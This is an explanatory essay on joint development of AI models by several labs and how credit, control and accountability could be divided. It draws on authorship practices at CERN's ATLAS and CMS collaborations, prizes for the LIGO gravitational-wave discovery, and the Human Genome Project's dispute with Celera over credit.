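# Joint development of advanced AI by several labs, and who gets the credit

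## What it means for several labs to build one AI system

Joint development of AI means that two or more organisations agree to contribute to building one AI system. The partners may be companies, universities or governments, and their agreement may be anything from a contract for computer time to an international treaty. Most of the best-known systems, such as OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude, are attributed to a single company. But some models already come from several organisations, and some proposals would have the leading labs (those that train models at or near the highest capability of their time) pool their work, with or without governments. Any such project raises the question of who built the system. Prizes, rankings, the power to switch the system off and the duty to pay for damage can depend on the answer.

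Suppose Lab A designs a model, Lab B supplies most of the computing power to train it, a government funds the work, and Lab C adapts the trained model for use in hospitals and releases it. This particular product would not exist without all four, so each has some claim to have built it. Yet most people would hesitate to say that the government built the model by funding it, or that Lab B did by supplying computing power.

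### How a large model comes about

A large AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs examples through the model, measures the errors and changes the weights so that later answers are slightly better. Anyone with the finished weights and enough chips can run the model.

Before training a model, researchers choose its architecture, the plan by which its layers connect, and test ideas in small runs. Lab A does this research in the puzzle. Several labs can share the work fairly easily because they can exchange ideas and code. Most leading models are already based on one published architecture, the transformer, and people don't list its inventors as co-builders of every chatbot that uses it.

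The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for policymakers, divides the rest of the work into six stages: data collection, pre-training, post-training, integration into a product, release, and monitoring afterwards. Different developers sometimes carry out different stages, so the puzzle arises in practice.

Developers first gather a huge amount of data from across the internet, remove duplicates and harmful material, and pay people to label some of what remains. Partners can divide this work in almost any way, such as by language or subject. A partner with a rare collection, such as a hospital group with decades of patient records, may matter more than its size suggests.

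In pre-training, the developer feeds the data through the model for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any task. The data, labour and computing power (compute) needed to build a leading system from scratch now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and the need for compute is a large part of the reason labs consider working together. Some developers own their chips and others rent them, so an outsider can supply compute without taking part in the research. Methods for training across several data centres have also reduced the dependence on a single large site, and in principle they would let each partner contribute hardware to one run. Decisions are harder to share than hardware, because a run produces one set of weights and a change to the data or the learning settings can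 affect all of them. Somebody therefore needs the final say during the run.

Post-training adapts the base model to a purpose. Developers train it further on examples from one field, or reward good answers and penalise bad ones. This takes less compute than pre-training but a great deal of human labour, and a second organisation can do it once it has the weights, as Lab C does. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, gains in capability since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. It would therefore be wrong to dismiss Lab C's work as finishing work, or to give nearly all the credit to whoever ran the pre-training on the basis of how earlier gains were made.

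Turning a model into a product is a further step. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. One company can build such a system on another's model. The developer can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights and sell access, or publish the weights for anyone to download. It cannot recall published weights, and users can remove their safeguards more easily. After release, somebody has to watch for problems and issue updates, a task that partners may well forget to assign.

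Distillation and secrecy both complicate the question of who built a system. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. The teacher's developer has contributed a good deal to the student but may not have agreed to any of this, so distillation alone does not make a joint project. Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to divide the credit. Developers disclose little about how they make their most advanced models, partly to protect trade secrets, so outsiders may not know who did what.

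### From shared standards to a treaty organisation

Labs can cooperate closely without building an AI system together. In September 2026 Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a common standards body. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was taking part, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, people familiar with the plan told reporters for The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explained that the plan is modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves. A Chinese summary by 李, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists the planned tasks as supporting outside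 testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, and accrediting auditors, none of which involves training a model.

The White House accord on AI is also a form of coordination. Its signatories, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, agreed in December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of that month and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Some executives want to go further and agree on a slower pace of development. Each company would still have its own model, weights and name on the product. Lawyers at Holland & Knight warn in *AI Pacing Agreements* that American courts could see such an agreement as a pact among competitors to restrict output, and that the US statute on cooperative research gives only partial protection.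 Coordination becomes joint development when the partners contribute something to the same system.

The loosest form of joint development is a supply contract in which lab B rents its chips to lab A and has no further say. B's position is then close to that of a printer who produces a novel. But a contract can give the supplier much more, such as a licence to use the model, a share of the revenue or a veto over its release. A supplier's role therefore depends largely on the terms of its contract.

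In a joint venture, A and B set up a new company, own it together and lend it staff and equipment. The new company can hold the weights and sign contracts, so there is a single company to sue and to name in announcements. Its parent companies stay separate and may go on training rival models. A consortium usually leaves its members as they were and binds them by an agreement about who does what. Often one member, the lead partner, directs the core research and development. If there is no lead partner, or the agreement is vague, outsiders may struggle to find anyone who can speak for the whole consortium.

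After a full merger, A and B are no longer independent owners. The merged lab is named as the builder of any model it releases, which can hide earlier work. For example, a model that A's researchers had nearly finished before the merger comes out under the new name. A treaty organisation, by contrast, is created and governed by states. Most proposals for one in AI are based on CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. Such organisations commonly have some immunity from national courts, which can make it harder for people they harm to sue them.

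This order, from loose to close, is approximate. A consortium with a strong lead partner can bind its members more tightly than a joint venture that only runs a data centre, and a treaty can create either a forum for discussion or a laboratory. For any given project, knowing who holds the weights and who can stop the training run is more useful than knowing the arrangement's legal form.

### Credit, control and accountability

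The question "Who built it?" combines questions that have different answers. Credit is public recognition for an achievement, through authorship, prizes, naming or rankings. Control is the power to decide what goes into the system, who may use it and when to withdraw it. Accountability is the duty to explain the system and answer for what it does, and liability is its legal form, a duty to pay for harm. Philosophers do not keep all these terms separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes moral responsibility as overlapping at various points with accountability, liability, blame and causation.

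*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) adopts the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the press. The actor has an enforceable obligation to explain and justify itself to the forum, and may face sanctions. Applying this definition requires settling who is accountable, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not have caused the harm, so a body can be accountable for a system it did not help design. It may be accountable because it has the most money, because it can best explain what happened, or because its position in a hierarchy carries the duty.

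For the four partners in the puzzle, the answers might look like this.

| Partner | Claim to credit | Means of control | What it may have to answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | The design and the research | Sets the terms on which C receives the weights | Flaws in the base model; vague advice on what it is fit for |
| Lab B | Compute, and perhaps the engineering that kept the run going | Can halt the run while it lasts; little afterwards | Supplying a project whose risks it had reason to check |
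| Government | The money, and perhaps the idea | Conditions on the grant; its own laws | Deadlines and weak oversight |
| Lab C | The adaptation and the product | Decides who gets access, and can withdraw the product | Testing for hospital use; monitoring after release |

Lab A would probably get most of the scientific credit, but B can shut the model down during training, and C can do so after release. If C publishes the weights, nobody can shut the model down everywhere, but the partners keep their claims to credit and their duties to answer for the model. An injured patient may have good reason to seek compensation from the government, which did none of the technical work but can afford to pay.

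A written rule can settle which labs count as having built a system, as when a forecasting question names a winner or a statute defines a "provider". But whoever writes the rule must first decide which question it should answer.

Recent attempts to assign responsibility for AI mostly deal with simpler cases. On 4 December 2026 King Charles III presented a set of voluntary principles at Buckingham Palace, before executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. One of them, quoted in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), reads: "Developers and deployers should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms." This fits labs A and C reasonably well, but it doesn't clearly cover lab B or the government, and "proportionate" doesn't specify how large each share should be.

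### The problem of many hands

Suppose the hospital system recommends a wrong dose and a child is hurt. The labs and the government each made a real mistake, but each mistake looks small compared with the injury. Lab A's training data contained an outdated dosing table. Lab B noticed odd results during the run and told no one. Lab C tested its adaptation only on adult cases. The government had insisted on release before the end of the budget year.

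When many people or bodies contribute to an outcome, it is hard to hold any of them responsible for it. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), Dennis Thompson described the problem in government, where many officials contribute to a decision in many different ways. He rejected the usual solutions, which assign moral responsibility by rank or spread it over the group, and argued for judging each person by what they caused and whether they could have chosen to act differently.

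Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computers in 1996. She observed that the people nearest to a software failure are often not the people whose decisions led to it. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, recount her argument that the problem arises at several levels at once. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions, and separate groups of engineers write different parts of the program. The program also depends on other programs, and the hardware may be at fault as well.

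Machine learning adds to this problem because different teams may frame the task, choose the type of model, train it and monitor it in use. Bias can enter with the choice of data and grow at later steps. Many developers also start from a model that another company has trained, which is itself the product of many hands. If that company never said clearly what its model was fit for, it may bear some of the blame when a developer puts the model to a bad use. Lab A is in the same position towards lab C. Cooper and colleagues regard tracing such harms as a technical challenge that people can meet, which would presumably require the partners to keep records of who did what.

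*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson 2017), a later treatment of the same problem, answers most of the defences the partners would probably offer. Lab A could say it did not know that C would treat children. For Thompson, ignorance excuses only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent, so A could be responsible without having foreseen this exact mistake if it should have known that mistakes of this kind were likely. Lab C could say it had no choice about the deadline, but that usually means it disliked its options, and delay may have been one of them. Lab B could say that another company would have supplied the chips if it had not. Thompson replies that if this excuse worked for one supplier, it would work for each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible.

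Lab B's excuse has some force on the question of credit. A supplier whose chips anyone could have replaced has a weak claim to a share of the prize, but it is just as accountable for what it knowingly helped to make. This seems to be the clearest reason for keeping credit and accountability separate, since a partner can deserve very little credit and still bear a good deal of accountability.

Even after the excuses are sorted out, blaming individuals alone leaves part of the harm unaccounted for. Thompson's example is the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, which began with an explosion that killed 11 workers on a rig where three companies shared the work. BP managers approved riskier pipes and casings than the company's own standards required. Halliburton used a cementing procedure with known flaws. Transocean skipped a certification that might have caught the faults, and when the rig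 exploded, the workers on it did not know who was in charge. Investigators could identify particular mistakes, but Thompson thinks even the total legal liability would fall short of the damage. Blaming only the organisations, however, would treat the careless and careful people inside them alike.

His remedy is to settle part of the matter in advance. Someone appoints particular people to oversee the project's structure. Their duty is to spot defects and fix them or press for change, so everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect it. He admits that this adds more hands, though with narrower duties. The overseers should not have a conflicting job. Before the spill, one US agency was responsible for both encouraging and regulating offshore drilling, and the government later split it up. The government in the puzzle would be badly placed to supervise the model because it has a similar conflict: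 it pays for the model and wants it released on time. Better overseers are hard to find because they also need to know the work from the inside, and the people who do will mostly have come from labs A, B and C.

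## How physics collaborations share credit: the Higgs boson and gravitational waves

For many years, experimental physicists have run projects with thousands of members, and they have detailed rules about who may sign the resulting papers. The largest of these projects are at CERN, near Geneva.

European states founded CERN by treaty in 1954. It builds and runs particle accelerators, including the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), an underground ring in which protons collide at almost the speed of light. Member states fund CERN through yearly subscriptions, and Britain's is £144 million, according to *Scientists celebrate as collaborations receive Breakthrough Prize*, a notice from UKRI, the country's public research funder.

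The ATLAS and CMS collaborations discovered the Higgs boson, though people often credit CERN, which mainly supplied the accelerator. The two collaborations built and run detectors around points where the protons collide, analyse the data and sign the papers. ATLAS has about 3,000 scientific authors at more than 170 institutions in 40 countries. National funding agencies provide its large project funds, and ATLAS's *The Collaboration* also mentions contributions from CERN and some universities.

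ATLAS governs itself. By its own 2011 description, each institution has one seat on a board that makes policy and organises elections, while the funding agencies sit on a separate board that controls the budgets and approves major strategic choices. In the hospital puzzle, CERN would be rather like Lab B, and the agencies like the government. ATLAS thanks CERN and the agencies in its papers' acknowledgements, but neither CERN nor the agencies sign the papers as organisations. Physicists who work for CERN can sign like any other member.

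### How a physicist becomes an ATLAS author

A physicist joins ATLAS through a member university or laboratory, but must complete a qualification task before signing its papers. Sorgner's *Constructing ‘Doable’ Dissertations in Collaborative Research* describes this task as a purely technical contribution that takes a student about half a year of full-time work. Typical tasks are maintaining software and redoing calibrations, according to ATLAS's teaching slides, *Experimental HEP Analyses*. One student Sorgner interviewed had wanted to do something more interesting, but the coordinators rejected it as "too close to analysis". The rule makes everyone do some of the work that the whole experiment depends on but that rarely leads to a paper.

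ATLAS makes exceptions for people who contribute to one result before they qualify. Kretschmann (2023) describes in *From internship to authorship* how he joined an ATLAS group while still at school and calculated reference values for a study of top quarks. ATLAS made him an author of that paper only. He then began his qualification task, improving the settings of a program that simulates collisions, and at 19 he was about to become the collaboration's youngest regular author.

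Qualified members sign every ATLAS physics paper, including papers on subjects they have never worked on, and they stay on the author list for a year after they leave. Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues (2020) explain in *A continuous integration and web framework* that ATLAS draws up the list for each paper based on who is a qualified member on a reference date, just before the first full draft circulates.

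In many sciences the first name on a paper belongs to the person who did most of the work, but ATLAS lists its authors alphabetically. ATLAS (2020) justified this to a European working group by explaining that a result requires people to build and calibrate the detector, write the software, simulate collisions, interpret the data and write the article. It therefore regards all members as "equal shareholders" of the data. Wissenschaftliche Integrität, a German commentary on research integrity, describes the same practice across large physics experiments and warns that first or last place in the list has no special meaning.

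Because 3,000 people can't write a paper together, a small team analyses the data and drafts the text. The chair of the publication committee appoints an editorial board, which reviews the analysis and decides whether it is worth publishing. The whole collaboration can then comment on the draft, and the comments are discussed at an approval meeting. After a second draft goes round, a closure meeting ends the editing, and the chair of the publication committee signs the paper off. The spokesperson, who is ultimately responsible for the scientific quality of ATLAS's results, does a final review. The paper then goes to a journal, whose referees review it again. Staff used to check by hand that the journal's proofs listed about 3,000 names and 200 institutes correctly, but software by Araque Espinosa and colleagues now does this.

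Members may still disagree with a result. At CDF, a collaboration at an American collider, drafts circulated until members reached consensus, which could take months or years. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) reports that dissenters could ask to have their names removed. Signing therefore involves some accountability, because each author could object or withdraw. That accountability is probably weak, since few of the thousands of authors can have checked any one analysis closely. The editorial board and the spokesperson have a much stronger duty. This arrangement is fairly close to Dennis Thompson's advice to appoint overseers in advance.

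Presenting results at conferences is one of the few ways for a young physicist to become known outside the collaboration. ATLAS ranks possible speakers by their contributions, by nominations from project leaders and their own institute, and by how long they have waited since their last talk. Since September 2020 members have also been able to volunteer for particular talks. All speakers must have done a minimum amount of technical work over the previous three years. The working group that ATLAS was answering later published its findings in *Recognition of Individuals in Large Collaborations* (Boumediene, Gangler and colleagues, 2022), which notes that some of the largest collaborations standardise their talks to control how important results are presented. Speakers dislike the lack of freedom, and audiences find the talks duller.

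### The Higgs boson and its prizes

In 2012 the ATLAS and CMS collaborations announced that they had found the Higgs boson, a particle that theorists had predicted in 1964 as part of an explanation of how other particles get their mass. They published separate papers in the same journal. Raynaud counted 2,932 authors on the ATLAS paper and 2,898 on the CMS paper. The names filled 13 of the 29 pages in the ATLAS paper and 17 of the 32 in the CMS paper.

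Three years later the collaborations combined their data and measured the particle's mass to within 0.25%. Their joint paper had 5,154 authors and ran to 33 pages, nine of them about the experiment. Physics Today's *First joint ATLAS and CMS paper sets record with 5154 authors* (2015) reported that both teams list everyone because they see no fair way to split the credit. A 2021 paper on the effects of COVID-19 vaccines has since broken the record for most authors, according to Horizons' *A new world record for participating authors*.

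The 2013 Nobel Prize in Physics went to two of the theorists, François Englert and Peter Higgs, and to none of the experimenters. The Nobel statutes allow at most three people to share a prize, so the academy that awards it could not have honoured everyone who signed the discovery papers. The statutes also let each awarding body decide whether to honour institutions, so the academy could have chosen a collaboration, but it has only ever given the physics prize to individuals. The limit of three does not fully explain the decision, because the academy left the third place empty even though three other theorists who had published much the same idea in 1964 were still alive. Choosing one of them, or one experimenter, would presumably have been harder to defend than choosing none.

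The Breakthrough Prize, which technology entrepreneurs fund, took nearly the opposite approach in 2025. Its physics award went to everyone in ATLAS, CMS and two smaller LHC collaborations, ALICE and LHCb, who had co-authored papers from the LHC's second period of data-taking published between 2015 and 15 July 2024. Columbia University's *Congratulations to the ATLAS Collaboration on being awarded the 2025 Breakthrough Prize* (2025) gives the total as 13,508 people. The foundation split the $3 million as follows; the last column divides each sum by the number of people.

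| Collaboration | Co-authors | Share of the prize | Per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | 5,345 | $1,000,000 | $187 |
| CMS | 4,550 | $1,000,000 | $220 |
| ALICE | 1,869 | $500,000 | $268 |
| LHCb | 1,744 | $500,000 | $287 |

ATLAS has far more winners than authors at any one time, because people joined and left over the nine years. In effect, who won depended on the collaborations' own authorship rules. Someone who completed a qualification task and signed papers for a year won on the same terms as someone who spent a decade on the detector.

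The shares are round sums that aren't proportional to the number of people in each collaboration, so an LHCb physicist would have received about 50% more than an ATLAS physicist. Nobody had to argue about this because the foundation, after consulting the experiments' leaders, gave all the money to a charity that pays for doctoral students to spend time at CERN. The spokespersons who had led the collaborations during those years received the prize on everyone's behalf, according to CERN (2025). Donating the money was sensible when it came to $187 each, but it would be much less likely to satisfy companies whose joint product earned billions.

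### Gravitational waves

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time that Einstein predicted about a century before anyone detected one. In September 2015, the LIGO project's two American observatories recorded a wave from a pair of merging black holes. The paper reporting the detection appeared in 2016 under the names of the LIGO and Virgo collaborations. Virgo's detector, in Italy, was out of service for an upgrade when the wave arrived. Virgo's members still signed the paper and shared credit for the discovery, because the two collaborations had agreed years earlier to pool their data and analyse it together.

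Two prizes in 2016 honoured both the founders and the large team behind the discovery of gravitational waves. The Gruber Cosmology Prize went to Ronald Drever, Kip Thorne and Rainer Weiss, together with the entire discovery team, according to SpaceRef's *Drever, Thorne, and Weiss Receive Gruber Cosmology Prize*. A special Breakthrough Prize gave the two groups different sums. According to Caltech, where Drever and Thorne were professors, the three founders shared $1 million equally and 1,012 contributors shared $2 million, which comes to about $333,000 for each founder and just under $2,000 for each contributor. The discovery paper listed 1,005 of the contributors as authors. The committee added seven others, so it evidently did not think the author list included everyone who deserved recognition.

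The 2017 Nobel Prize went to Weiss, Thorne and Barry Barish. Drever had died that March, and the prize is not awarded posthumously. Barish was not one of the founders, but he had led LIGO through its construction. Within about 18 months, different committees had recognised different sets of people for the same discovery. Each choice was defensible, but the Nobel committee could name no more than three winners, so it had to leave out nearly all of the thousand people in the team.

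Weiss gave much of the credit to someone outside the laboratory. In a comment on the page for the Breakthrough Prize's *Rainer Weiss and the LIGO Contributors*, he wrote that the research would never have happened without Richard Isaacson, who was in charge of gravitational research at the US National Science Foundation. Isaacson contributed to the science and also persuaded the agency to fund an expensive project that might have failed. His role suggests that funders can contribute more than money. An official who sees early that a project is worth the risk, and fights for it, seems to deserve more credit than one who approves the money once success is likely.

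### What outsiders can't see

The information scientist Blaise Cronin coined the term "hyperauthorship" for papers with very many authors, and Bang Science's *CERN Collaboration Makes History* (2015) applied it to the joint Higgs paper. Cronin's 2001 article was largely about medicine, where some papers carried the names of people who had done little or nothing. In physics, the usual complaint is that readers of the paper can't find out what each author did, even though most ATLAS authors have earned their place.

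*Large publishing consortia produce higher citation impact research* (2019) found 755 ATLAS articles in high-energy and nuclear physics journals between 2010 and 2018. A physicist who was an author throughout could in principle list all of them on a CV, as could nearly everyone else in the collaboration. In 2008 a working group of the international physics union concluded that hiring and promotion committees in this field could no longer rely mainly on publication lists (IUPAP, 2008), but committees haven't always adjusted. *Fractional Authorship in Nuclear Physics* (2015) mentions a major American university that delayed a particle physicist's promotion for lack of first-author papers, although first place in an alphabetical author list depends on surname.

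Physicists have mixed feelings about the system. In 2018 a European committee that plans future accelerators surveyed 1,355 people and found the most unhappiness in the largest collaborations and among those early in their careers. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, but a later consultation by Boumediene and colleagues, in which 64 of the 81 collaborations approached took part, also found that the difficulty grew with size. It depended little on the field. Two complaints seem especially serious. Technical work often stays in internal notes, so the people who do it have little to show for it. Internal review can also outlast a young researcher's contract, so the paper appears after they have had to look for another job.

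Jeremy Birnholtz examined physicists' views of authorship in 2006, and Sorgner cites his work on the question of how people recognise individual achievements inside and outside a collaboration. Her own study, based on 15 interviews, looks at doctoral theses, where the question can't be avoided because a thesis must have one author. In one case, a student proposed an ambitious improvement to an analysis, but it was not ready in time and the others on the team needed to graduate. The coordinators found him another task and, when his adviser objected that it was too small, enlarged it until he could "claim ownership of" something. Someone was evidently keeping track of who was doing what in that case, but another student discovered after several months' work that a colleague had nearly finished the same task and the coordinators had lost track.

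ATLAS's main reply to the objection is that credit cannot be divided fairly. In its teaching slides, it says the experiment is too complicated to disentangle indirect contributions. Shorter author lists would tend to reward whoever did the final analysis and leave out the people who made it possible. In 2019 ATLAS set up a group to consider whether members could use the collaboration's simulations and tools in technical papers published under a few names. After four months the group advised against this, fearing that people would turn to quick projects instead of slow and delicate calibration work, and would quarrel over who was on each list. Those fears are plausible but may be exaggerated, since ATLAS already allows shorter lists on some papers about the detector.

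Defenders of long author lists can also point to how much ordinary authorship leaves out. *The sum of it all* (2016) recounts a study by Grit Laudel, who interviewed researchers and analysed 133 publications. About half of the contributions to them received no public recognition, and another third were mentioned only in the acknowledgements. Shorter author lists make it easier to guess who did the most, but they can fail to reflect most of the work.

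ATLAS also records who did what, but doesn't publish it. Its Glance database lists members' contributions and every role they have held, and an internal note for each analysis describes what the team members did. Senior colleagues can use these records when they write references, but outside hiring committees can't check them and have to trust the referee. Publishing the notes would help, but ATLAS opposes it because readers would then judge people mainly on analysis, and the detector's builders could become second-class physicists. Boumediene and colleagues also report worries that the notes may contain mistakes, that rival experiments could use them to publish first, and that members might compete to write them.

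Other collaborations have found partial remedies that don't require such openness. Some name a member of the analysis team as corresponding author, or have the publication board certify the key contributors. Some cite the relevant doctoral theses, or give "builder" status to people who did important infrastructure work. These measures mostly help a few people on each paper and leave the long author list unchanged.

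A more radical idea is to replace authorship with contributorship, which lists each person beside a description of what they did. Many journals use CRediT, a standard list of 14 roles such as software, formal analysis and supervision. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors strongly encourages journals to adopt such a policy. But the committee's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* concedes that role descriptions don't show how much someone did or how well. In ATLAS, for example, several hundred people could truthfully claim the software role on every paper.

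The CRediT roles would help only partly in crediting the four partners in the hospital puzzle. One role covers providing resources, including computing, so Lab B's engineers would be credited, though many papers would not list them as authors. The funding role goes to whoever obtained the money, so it would not fit an official like Isaacson, who was on the funder's side, even if the project could not have started without him.

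### Long author lists in AI

Reports on leading AI models now have lists of names comparable in length to those on CERN papers. Google's 2025 report on its Gemini 2.5 models names more than 3,000 people. An engineer can point to such a list when looking for a job, and it helps correct stories that credit the model to a chief executive or a few star researchers. But the names alone don't show who designed the architecture, who spent a week testing the product, or who could have delayed the release.

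OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 groups people by area, such as pre-training, vision and deployment, and names those who led parts of the work. It also credits Microsoft, whose cloud division helped design and manage the training infrastructure. Microsoft's position is much like CERN's in an ATLAS paper, since each supplied a machine that the work depended on and appears in the acknowledgements.

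If several labs built a model together, readers would probably judge each lab's share of the credit by its number of names on the author list. That would favour labs with large staffs and give every lab a reason to add people who had done very little. ATLAS's institutes could have the same reason to add names, but each new author normally has to spend about six months on work that benefits the whole experiment. A joint AI project with a shared author list would need a comparable requirement, and the labs would have to agree on it before they knew whose names it would exclude.

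## The human genome: a consortium and a company declared joint winners

The public Human Genome Project and a company called Celera Genomics raced to sequence the human genome, and agreed on how to share credit only a few weeks before they announced their results. Members of a physics collaboration, by contrast, agree on this before they discover anything. On 26 June 2000 President Bill Clinton declared that both groups had completed a first survey of the genome. Scientists from the two groups later argued over whether Celera had really produced a sequence of its own, and who was first still depends on what one counts.

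### The public project and its open data

The human genome is a sequence of about 3 billion chemical "letters" of DNA. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 as a 15-year effort to read it. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* lists the project's members as the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Japan and China. About 20 groups took part, according to The Scientist's *The Human Genome Consortium paper*. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the work on human DNA. This gave them a great deal of influence over the rules, as Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018) explain in *The Bermuda Triangle*.

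The best known of these rules are the Bermuda Principles. At a meeting in Bermuda in February 1996, the project's leaders agreed that laboratories would put new DNA sequences into public databases every day. Biologists usually shared data when they published a paper, and an American policy of 1992 had given the project's scientists six months to release theirs. John Sulston and Robert Waterston brought the idea of daily release from research on a nematode worm, where it had helped laboratories coordinate their work and check its quality. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to their policies on publicly funded research to stay in the project.

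Open data created a problem with credit, because anyone could analyse a sequence before its producers had written their paper. Between 1998 and 2003, the project revised the principles several times to say how outsiders could use the data and still be fair to the producers. These revisions relied on voluntary compliance, and a commercial rival had less reason than most to comply.

That rival appeared in 1998, when the biologist Craig Venter announced that his new company, Celera, would sequence the genome within three years, four years ahead of the public project and more cheaply. It would release data every three months instead of every day. When the project's scientists objected, Venter replied that a company did not have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". According to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*, the public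 project responded by asking for more money and giving priority to a rough draft.

### Two ways to put a genome together

No machine can read a human chromosome from end to end. The machines of the time produced "reads" of about 550 letters, and software joined them wherever the end of one read matched the beginning of another. This is hard because many stretches of human DNA recur almost unchanged in different places, so two reads can seem to fit together when they come from different chromosomes.

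The public project dealt with repeats by mapping first. It broke the genome into pieces of about 150,000 letters, worked out where each piece belonged, then cut each one into small fragments and read them. A mistake in reassembling the fragments could affect only one small region, but the mapping took a lot of effort.

Celera skipped the mapping and cut up the whole genome at once, a method called whole-genome shotgun sequencing. It prepared fragments of roughly 2,000, 10,000 and 50,000 letters and read both ends of each. Because the expected distance between the two ends was known, the software could use a pair of reads to bridge a repeat or a gap. Celera and its partners had already sequenced the fruit fly this way, but repeats make up only about 3% of the part of the fly's genome they assembled. Strivens (2000) reported in *Life Will Never Be the Same* that geneticists still disagreed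 in May 2000 about whether the method would work on a genome as large as the human one.

### How the two sides arranged a tie

In late April 2000 Francis Collins, who led the public project, phoned Ari Patrinos, who ran the US Department of Energy's part of it. Patrinos invited Collins and Venter to his house on 7 May and served beer and pizza. They met there three more times, the last in the week before the announcement, according to the transcript of the press briefing on announcement day (White House, 2000). Like Richard Isaacson in the LIGO project, Patrinos was a funding agency official who did more than approve budgets. An Associated Press report carried by News On 6 (2000) also gave Clinton some of the credit for calming the rivalry.

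The two sides agreed to announce their results together, try to publish at the same time, and hold a joint conference afterwards to compare methods, none of which required measuring which group was ahead. Celera's scientists later wrote that the talks were meant to reduce the hostile rhetoric and show that both teams were working for the public good.

The groups had reached different points. Collins said in the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England* (2000) that the public project had mapped fragments covering 97% of the genome and sequenced about 85%. Celera had begun sequencing only in September 1999, but it had already assembled data from five people into a single sequence. The word "survey" was vague enough to cover both achievements. The White House's *President Clinton Announces the Completion of the First Survey* (2000) made a slightly stronger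 claim, that both groups had completed an initial sequencing.

At the briefing, a reporter asked how Celera would make money from public data. "Hopefully it won't," Venter replied. "Celera has independently sequenced the genome." The two groups published in the same week of February 2001, the consortium in *Nature* and Celera in *Science*, which let readers check his claim.

### Was Celera's sequence its own?

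Celera's paper, *The sequence of the human genome* (2001), reported two assemblies (reconstructed sequences), and its abstract stated that both combined Celera's data with the public project's. Celera was entitled to do this because the consortium had put its data online for anyone to use. But in March 2002 Waterston, Lander and Sulston, who led laboratories in the consortium, argued in *On the sequencing of the human genome* that the result was neither an independent sequence nor a meaningful test of Celera's method.

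Waterston and colleagues noted that Celera had not published an assembly of its own data alone, and looked at how it had used the public data. Celera had cut the consortium's sequences into artificial reads of 550 letters, each overlapping the next by exactly half. Real reads fall at random, so if they cover a genome twice over on average, they miss about 14% of it (by a standard formula, the share missed is about *e*⁻²). Celera's evenly spaced reads missed nothing, and each had a large overlap with its neighbour, so the team suspected that Celera's software could simply join the consortium's sequences back together.

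To test this, they cut up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 and reassembled it. With evenly spaced reads at twofold coverage, half of the sequence ended up in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 letters. With random reads, that length was about 2,000 letters at twofold coverage and 11,000 at fivefold, roughly the coverage Celera had from its own reads. They also pointed out that Celera's second assembly had used the consortium's mapped pieces to sort the reads by region, and that Celera had based all its biological findings on this assembly. Both assemblies depended on the consortium's maps to place sequences on chromosomes.

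Maher reports in *Public-Private Genome Debate Resurfaces* that Celera's scientists replied two weeks later. In *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome*, Myers, Sutton and colleagues wrote that they had started from 677,708 separate stretches of public sequence in no overall order and had used Celera's own paired reads to order them. They also objected that chromosome 22 makes up only 1% of the genome and that its finished sequence was much cleaner than most of the public data.

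Myers and colleagues repeated the experiment under harder conditions. When the software accepted only perfect matches, it assembled chromosome 22 into 781 pieces. The count rose to 2,433 when the software tolerated the errors found in real data, and to 10,142 when it had to assemble the rest of the genome at the same time. This seriously weakens the claim that the software would simply have reassembled the public sequences. But even in the hardest case, half of chromosome 22 lay in pieces of at least 20,400 letters, longer than Waterston and colleagues got from random reads at fivefold coverage. The teams used different software, so the comparison is rough, but the even spacing seems to have preserved some of the consortium's work.

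Myers and colleagues conceded that neither assembly was a completely "pure" use of the shotgun method, so the 2001 paper could not serve as proof that Celera could have managed alone. The two sides still disagreed in a second exchange in 2003. Waterston, Lander and Sulston (2003) repeated in *More on the sequencing of the human genome* that Celera had reported only joint assemblies. In *The independence of our genome assemblies*, Adams, Sutton and colleagues (2003) called that analysis incorrect.

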